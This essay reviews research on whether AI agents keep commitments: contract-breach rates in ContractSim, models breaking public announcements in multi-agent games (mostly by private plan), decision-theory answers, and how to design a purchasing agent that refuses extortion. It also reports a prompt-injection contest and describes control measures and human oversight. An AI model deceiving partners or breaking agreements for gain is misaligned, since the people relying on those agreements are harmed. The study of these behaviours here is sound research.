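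The breach rates stayed high even when a competent supplier could fulfill the contract 95 percent of the time, so the difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the breaches. The wording mattered more, at least for Claude. Sajja and colleagues also presented the game as a contract for hotel cleaning or AI hosting, with larger sums of money but the same structure. Across both roles and all three kinds of partner, Claude broke the contract first in 32 percent of catering games and 57 percent of AI hosting games. A settled disposition to keep agreements shouldn't depend so much on the product being supplied.

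### What instructions change

The standard prompt instructed the models to maximize their utility. Breaking a one-off contract that nobody enforces may be the best way to do that, so the high rates of breach partly reflect this instruction.

The experimenters then added instructions. In one, they told the model to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally and to plan ahead so that it wouldn't have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke one. Breach rates fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. With both kinds of guidance, customers' earnings fell toward those of the conditional complier, and suppliers' earnings fell well below that level. The suppliers may have been poor at planning for spoilage and price rises once they could no longer escape a bad contract by breaking it.

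These results show that a developer can make a model more reliable, but they don't show that the model treats having made an agreement as a reason to keep it. The first instruction gives it an additional goal. The second gives it a reason that a defender of the act-by-act view would also accept, since breaching now means losing future business.

### The argument that compliance is rational

In an appendix, Sajja and colleagues argue that complying can be rational even in a single contract without enforcement if the agent is resolute, meaning that it carries out the plan that was best at the outset. The argument requires that both parties prefer a kept contract to no deal, that the partner prefer no deal to being exploited, and that the partner know the agent's plan before signing. The partner might know the plan from the agent's past conduct or, if both are AI agents, by simulating the agent.

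Suppose goods cost a supplier 5 to produce, are worth 15 to a customer, and sell for 10. These invented figures give the following payoffs if the supplier signs:

| Customer's plan | Customer | Supplier | Does the supplier sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Pay nothing | 15 | −5 | No, so both get 0 |
| Withhold the last 2 | 7 | 3 | Yes |

If the only choices are to pay in full or pay nothing, a resolute customer plans to pay in full, because 5 is better than 0, and does so even though it already has the goods. But the third plan is better still for the customer. The supplier can see that the customer will cheat it out of 2 and signs anyway, because a profit of 3 is better than none. When this plan is available, a resolute customer plans the small breach and carries it out.

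In a second version of the argument, both parties can cheat, and each is advised to comply only as long as the other does. The threat of stopping deters cheating well early in a contract but poorly at the end, when little remains to withhold. Sajja and colleagues accept that both arguments can fail for breaches that are small and late.

GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches seem to fall in this gap. It withheld an average of about 30 per game from suppliers who would have made about 49 if both sides had kept the contract. On those averages, a supplier who foresaw the breach would still have gained by signing.

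Repeated dealings can make compliance rational even on the act-by-act view. If one breach ends all future dealings, the customer should comply when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where δ is how much it values the next contract relative to this one, T is its payoff from cheating, R is its payoff from complying, and P is its payoff once neither side cooperates. In the example, withholding the last 2 gives a threshold of (7 − 5)/(7 − 0), or about 0.29, so a customer who values the next contract at least 29 percent as much as this one should pay in full.

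### Broken announcements

People also make commitments less formally, by saying what they are going to do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they announce. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down what it planned to do and say, made a public announcement, and then chose an action after seeing everyone's announcements. Nothing enforced the announcements, but the agents saw afterward what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each other.

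The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill equally, whatever they order | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| El Farol Bar: going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Tragedy of the Commons: too large a total catch ruins the lake | 74 | 54 | 10 |
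| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must volunteer or everyone loses | 29 | 62 | 66 |
| Public Goods: contributions help the group but cost the giver | 26 | 20 | 88 |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15 | 0 | 25 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where all five agents chose the highest effort, but it broke most of its announcements in Volunteer's Dilemma.

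Shi and colleagues counted a breach as planned if the model's private plan already differed from its announcement. In the games where models broke their word most often, more than 90 percent of breaches were planned. The share was much lower elsewhere, at 4.5 percent for GPT-5.2 in Volunteer's Dilemma and below half for GPT-5.2 in El Farol, Claude in Volunteer's Dilemma and Llama in Tragedy of the Commons. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal what produced the choices. The prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

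An agent that announces one action while planning another never intended to do what it announced. Only unplanned breaches resemble those of Gauthier's farmer and Kavka's toxin drinker, and they were a minority of breaches in most of the games.

Breaking an announcement can also benefit everyone else. In Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, close to the 3 they would get from full cooperation. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often but ordered the expensive dish, and earned 2. Although the Llama agents were cooperating, they gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07 out of 5.

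Greater honesty does not always bring cooperation either. In Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 percent in the second, but it kept ordering the expensive dish. It broke fewer announcements because it had stopped announcing that it would order the cheap one.

Mixed groups did badly when their members treated announcements differently. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Shi and colleagues conclude that some models treat announcements as binding and others treat them as non-binding. That explanation doesn't fit every group, since two Llama agents dining with three GPT-5.2 agents came out 2.85 ahead.

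### When agents can read each other's code

Llama might have done better if it could have checked what the others would do. In theory, program equilibrium allows such checks, because players submit programs that read each other before acting. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can use these checks.

The experimenters first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the experimenters removed comments and descriptive names from the code, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name. Both figures are just above the accuracy that made refusal worthwhile in the earlier extortion example. But predicting how a short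 program treats a cooperator is a different task from predicting whether an AI agent will give in to a threat.

In a second experiment, agents using the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and rewrote them over ten rounds. Some had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The second group, the cooperative agents, lost only a moderate amount to the other two.

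Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the payoffs to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents could sustain itself. In a harder game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. Letting agents read each other's code therefore didn't guarantee cooperation. The agents read their opponent's code mostly in the first round. After that, they relied mainly on how the opponent had played before, which wouldn't help them in a single encounter.

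### Answers to Newcomb-like problems

Other researchers ask models which decision theory they accept. In June 2025, *every major llm endorses newcomb one boxing* found that every model tested would take one box in Newcomb's problem, though none mentioned functional or updateless decision theory. A follow-up, *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, tested models from early 2026 and added the case where a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The models took one box and chose to smoke. Functional decision theory is usually thought to recommend both choices, unlike causal or evidential decision theory.

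The models may be repeating what they have read. A commenter on the 2025 test noticed that some answers called the predictor "Omega", a name common on LessWrong but not used by most philosophers. DTBench, a set of 537 questions from Redwood Research, is meant to measure understanding separately from opinion. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have correct answers and 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box. In an earlier study from 2024, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote most of the DTBench questions, and others found that models with a better grasp of decision theory were more likely to take one box.

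*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead uses such questions to measure how similar two agents are, based on how often they give the same answers. Its main finding is that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. This fits functional decision theory, which recommends cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies.

Training can weaken that reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment in which Kimi K2.6 played against a copy of itself. Cooperating took 1 point from the model and gave the copy 2. The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

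Suppose eight of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and averages −0.07, while each defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages 1.07. Training therefore favors defection, even though the model would score 1 if it always cooperated and 0 if it always defected. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. When asked whether cooperating with a twin was irrational, it answered yes 18 times out of 20, up from none.

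The experimenters designed this setup to make the effect easy to produce and have no good estimate of how large it would be when commercial models are trained. But the experiment does show that an AI developer could unintentionally make a model less willing to cooperate with copies of itself.

The same experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory was correct, and each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol broke 90 percent of its contracts as a customer in ContractSim. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the supplier in ContractSim was a program that followed fixed rules and didn't predict what its customer would do. Withholding the last payment couldn't have changed whether the supplier delivered, so functional decision theory gave the model no reason to pay. A better test would use a supplier that predicts whether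 the customer will pay in full before deciding whether to sign.

### Agreements and threats

Even a model that passed that test might give in to extortion. Breaking a contract brings the agent a profit at its partner's expense, whereas giving in to a threat limits a loss that somebody else is trying to impose. The main theories of commitment treat the two cases differently:

| Approach | Final payment, after delivery | One-off threat, already made |
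|---|---|---|
| Act-by-act view | Withhold it | Give in |
| Gauthier's 1994 test | Pay it | Give in |
| Updateless choice | Pay it if the supplier would otherwise have refused to sign | Refuse if refusers receive few enough threats |

A model that always made its final payment could be following either of the last two approaches, and only its response to a threat would show which. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues presented threats to language models in their work on surrogate goals, but they were testing whether a model treated a harmless threat like a real one.

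ContractSim comes closest to testing refusal when it pairs the models with an exploiter. When the partner broke the contract first, the models stopped complying at some point in at least 89 percent of games. Claude Opus 5 was slow to stop as a supplier and lost about 20 on average. But a supplier saves money when it stops cooking for a customer who doesn't pay, so even an agent that decides act by act would stop. None of these experiments put a model in the position of the extortion victim, who is worse off refusing than giving in.

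## How an AI agent could refuse extortion without recalculating each time

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent can pay invoices from a company account, read supplier contracts and place orders through the company's ordering system. An extorter breaks into that system and tells the agent that a program already running will wipe the system unless the agent hands over the supplier records within an hour. As in the earlier extortion case, the company loses 10 if the agent hands over the records and 50 if the system is wiped, and the extorter has spent 3 and would gain 10 from the records.

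An AI agent's designer can decide how the agent will respond to extortion before anyone threatens it, an advantage most human victims lack. The main theories of commitment lead to different designs. The discussion of those designs below is mostly inference, and no study has compared them on agents facing extortion.

### Four ways to build the agent

On the act-by-act view, a competent agent will hand over the records, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. A designer who accepts this view and wants to deter extorters must therefore bind the agent externally. The designer could give the agent access to only one supplier's record at a time. The system could hold any larger export for 24 hours, which is longer than the extorter's deadline, or require a second person to approve it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models a similar arrangement, in which an agent passes some decisions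 to a person or a more capable system, and a verifier blocks any departure from the agreed policy. In the model, whoever receives these decisions makes them well, but a manager woken at two in the morning may not.

These controls also cost money. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes tasks can make an AI agent more expensive than a person. As with the earlier bond, the controls are worth buying only if they prevent enough threats. They must cover every way of giving in, because if the agent can't export records but can still send money, the extorter will ask for money.

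Under Gauthier's original theory, the designer would give the agent a detectable disposition to refuse, though under his 1994 test the agent would give in to a one-off threat. With the earlier figures, the disposition would work only if extorters could tell refusers from payers more than five times in six. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that they can build up reputations. An extorter could then look up whether this kind of agent had ever given in. A refusal rule written in ordinary code would also be easier to check than a neural network, which Lin and colleagues describe as opaque to other agents.

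A model's own disposition to refuse extortion may be too unstable to advertise. In the contract experiments by Sajja and colleagues, for example, the models' breach rates depended heavily on their instructions. Letting outsiders test the agent until they trust its refusal is also risky, because an extorter could use the same access to search for a message that makes it give in.

Under both resolute choice and non-reconsideration, the agent adopts a settled policy of refusal, with stated triggers for review. A resolute agent may work out that handing over the records would be better now and refuse anyway, whereas an agent that doesn't reconsider never makes the comparison. A designer can enforce non-reconsideration by having one process read incoming messages and another, which never receives the threat, control exports. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly used separate contexts, so that the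 step that chose a response to a threat had no access to the threat's original wording. This had fewer side effects on the model's other behavior than fine-tuning or a simple prompt.

For the purchasing agent, the triggers might look like this:

| What happens | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The extorter threatens more damage or shortens the deadline | Keeps refusing |
| The extorter proves that it has access to the system | Alerts the security team and keeps refusing |
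| Someone in the same conversation claims to be the finance director | Treats the claim as part of the attack |
| The company's own monitoring detects a wipe in progress | Disconnects the backups and keeps refusing |
| A message describes a danger to someone's life | Calls a person at once but hands over nothing |
| Two named officers change the policy through the company's control system | Follows the new policy |

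Under updateless choice, the designer would list policies before deployment, estimate how extorters would respond to each, and install the policy with the best expected result. If extorters threaten every company whose agent would give in, refusing is the better policy as long as they threaten fewer than one in five of the companies whose agents refuse. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews research suggesting that delegating to an autonomous agent can work as a commitment, because it stops people from changing course partway through a game.

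The updateless argument for refusing also depends on extorters predicting the victim well. Human extorters can't simulate a human victim, but they may be able to buy access to the purchasing agent's model and rehearse the threat on it. If the copy refuses every time, they have a good reason to choose another target. The agent would then be closer than any human victim to the blackmail cases philosophers imagine, though the extorter would also need to know the agent's instructions and controls.

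### How recalculating helps the extorter

Suppose the agent decides each case afresh and is certain that handing over the records would prevent the wipe. If it thinks refusing would lead to a wipe with probability w, it compares a loss of 10 from handing over the records with an expected loss of 50w from refusing, and refuses only if w is below 0.2. Much of its evidence about w comes from the extorter, who can delete a test folder, name employees or describe what happened to earlier victims. If the agent starts with an estimate of 0.15, the extorter can make it comply by raising that estimate to 0.25.

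What sellers show AI shopping agents already affects what the agents choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that their choices follow systematic, exploitable patterns. In one of its experiments, a seller's AI model receives data on how often an AI shopper picks each of eight products, then rewrites one product's description to appeal to that shopper, with instructions not to invent features. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites another experiment in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text caused large, predictable shifts in AI agents' choices.

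Extorters can also lie. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pressure other agents that were reviewing their requests. Reviewers that rejected a request after a threat usually named the threat and set it aside, but deception changed reviewers' decisions far more than coercion did. An agent that resists open threats well might therefore still hand over the records if it believes a false message that the company's backups have failed.

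Choosing the best response each time can be harmful even when the agent tells only the truth. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker can't tell which, it makes a minor attack and the defender gets a payoff of 2. If an AI can prove to the attacker that the defender is strong, and does so whenever this helps, a strong defender is safe and gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI wants to help and sends the best message every time. The defender would be better off on average if the AI had committed to saying nothing.

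The purchasing agent could face the same problem if the extorter asks whether the company has backups. If the agent answers only when the company has them, its silence will reveal when it doesn't. A rule against ever discussing backups avoids this, but the agent has to follow the rule even when a truthful answer would end the attack.

Repetition makes these weaknesses more serious. A clerk who has turned down nineteen versions of a demand will probably be suspicious of the twentieth, but a new copy of an AI agent may remember none of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which people hid instructions in material that AI agents were reading. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, and some attacks worked on several models.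 If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 139 tries at the lower rate and 8 at the higher.

These numbers don't carry over directly to extortion. The contestants were tricking agents, not threatening them, and they knew more about their targets than most real attackers would. Developers have also released newer models since. But the arithmetic applies to any agent with a small chance of giving in to each new message. A company can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts and having copies of the agent share a record of the threats they receive.

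Designers can also test an agent repeatedly before deploying it. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that may go through the same test several times without remembering earlier runs, and that is deployed only if it behaves as intended. Because the agent can't tell a test from real use, even one with bad goals has an incentive to behave well most of the time. A company could stage extortion demands in the same way. But even if the agent refused 500 in a row, its failure rate could still be about 0.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, an extorter would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 115 independent tries.

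Identical copies also create a conflict of interest between a vendor and its customers. Suppose an extorter who succeeds against one customer's agent goes on to use the same message against the agents of k other customers, each of whom loses 10. Refusing would cost the first customer 40 more than giving in, so refusing is better for the customers as a group if k is more than 4. But the first customer gains nothing from protecting the others and would rather have an agent that gives in. A customer who can change the agent's policy could therefore undermine a reputation that the other customers rely on.

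Extorters can also automate their side. According to Israel National News' *Using AI agent* (2026), Russian hackers who had stolen hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company used AI to decide how much to demand and to negotiate the payment. An agent that bargains over each threat may face a program that adjusts every message to the agent's last reply.

An extorter can argue that a fixed rule doesn't apply, for example by describing the demand as an audit or a supplier's contractual right. A rule that said "refuse extortion" would require the agent to judge every such claim. A rule against sending bulk records to anyone outside an approved list is easier to follow, because the agent doesn't have to decide whether the request is extortion. It also leaves the agent free to negotiate with a supplier who threatens to stop deliveries unless the price goes up, which is usually ordinary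 bargaining.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach with a short list of "hard constraints." Claude should stay firm against any seemingly compelling argument for violating one, even an argument it came up with itself. It may admit that the argument is interesting and plausible and still decline. The constraints cover extreme cases, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Handing over supplier records isn't on the list, so a company that wanted equally firm behavior from a purchasing agent would have to arrange it separately.

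### What a fixed refusal can cost

The designer may have misjudged how extorters behave, so that refusing leads to worse results on average than giving in would. A human purchasing department might notice and change its practice, but an agent that never reopens the question will repeat the mistake, and so will every copy of it. Anthropic's constitution accepts a similar risk with its hard constraints, which it acknowledges may sometimes be wrong.

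The company can limit the damage by reviewing the policy on a schedule, using records from many incidents and without an extorter's deadline. This is no longer strictly updateless choice, because the reviewers will use probabilities the designer didn't have before deployment. But an extorter has much less influence over a quarterly review than over an agent that has an hour to decide.

Either choice may harm other people. The supplier records contain bank details, so handing them over would expose the suppliers to fraud. That might be wrong even if it saved the company money. But if the company makes parts for hospital ventilators, a wipe could delay deliveries that patients depend on. A designer who considered only the company's losses of 10 and 50 would overlook both the suppliers and the patients. This is why the agent's table includes a rule to call a person when someone's life may be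 in danger. An extorter can invent such a danger, but that will only make the agent call a person.

Real emergencies can also look like staged ones. Suppose a server is failing and the head of IT, locked out of her work account, writes from a personal address to ask the agent to export the records before they disappear. An extorter could send the same message. Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in certain contests, an AI that can't tell a defender from an attacker can't give the defender all the help she needs without giving the attacker what he needs. Their proof is about advice, but the purchasing agent faces a similar choice when it can't verify who is writing.

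Suppose the company receives one genuine request like this each year and two fake ones. It loses 50 if the agent refuses the genuine request and 10 each time the agent grants a fake one. An agent that judges each message separately estimates a one-in-three chance that the message is genuine. It expects a loss of about 17 from refusing and about 7 from exporting the records, so it exports them. But once extorters learn that this works, they may send twenty fakes a year. The company would then lose 200 a year if the agent granted every request and 50 if it refused them all.

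An agent that kept track of the fakes would eventually go back to refusing, because exporting is worse than refusing once there are more than five fakes for each genuine request, but a new copy without those records might not. Refusing every request still means a loss of 50 in the genuine emergency, so it would be better to give the head of IT another way to prove who she is, such as a hardware key or a call to a number the company already has on file.

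*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that an agent uncertain about the goals of its principal, the person or organization it acts for, is more likely to ask for clarification. That would help against extortion only if the agent asked through a channel the extorter doesn't control, because a reply to the message it had just received might go to the extorter.

### Who may release the agent

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent's mandate as a record that its principal creates by authorizing it to act and can revoke. The manufacturer is the principal here, so it can release the agent from its refusal. Neither the extorter nor an employee copied into the conversation can do so. The manufacturer should name the people who can act on its behalf before any threat arrives. Requiring two of them to approve a release makes it harder for an extorter to succeed by frightening or impersonating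 one.

This makes the agent's commitment less rigid, which an extorter may exploit. Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives people an incentive to hand decisions to AI. They cite the Soviet Dead Hand system, which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Its automatic response was meant to make the deterrent credible, but it would also have left little chance of stopping a launch once the system was triggered.

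The purchasing agent doesn't need such an extreme commitment. As in the earlier case, extortion loses money if the officers release the agent and hand over the records less than 30 percent of the time. That limit would be much lower if AI made threats cheaper.

The agent's refusal can't deter an extorter who expects the officers to overrule it. The officers face the same choice between losing 10 and losing 50, so they need their own reason or rule for refusing. But the agent's refusal can protect the company from extorters who target the agent because it acts quickly and without supervision.

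The power to change or stop the agent is separate from the power to release it from its commitment in a particular case. The people responsible for the agent should be able to shut it down, correct it or replace it at any time, without having to persuade it first. The agent may check that an instruction comes from them, but it shouldn't treat an authentic correction as another attempt to make it give in. If it did, the firmness that protected the company from extorters would also prevent the company from fixing a mistaken policy. Anthropic's constitution likewise combines firmness against persuasion with a very high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight.

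A commitment to refuse extortion is easier to reconcile with human correction than a commitment to retaliate. If the company switches off the purchasing agent during an attack, the agent still hasn't handed over any records, so its commitment gives it no reason to resist shutdown. An agent committed to retaliating would break that commitment by letting someone switch it off. A designer who wants the agent to stay correctable should therefore limit it to refusing and leave any retaliation to people. No experiment has tested whether current models behave differently under the two kinds of commitment.

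People who have the power to intervene may not use it well. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. An officer alerted by the purchasing agent in the middle of the night might likewise approve whatever the agent is doing. The alert should therefore include the original message and the evidence from the company's own monitoring, so the officer can assess the situation independently.

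Hammond and colleagues also recommend research on AI systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly and openly when circumstances change. The purchasing agent's company can revise the policy with its suppliers, its insurer or the agent's vendor. But if the agent renegotiates with the extorter, it again has to decide whether to give in to each new threat.
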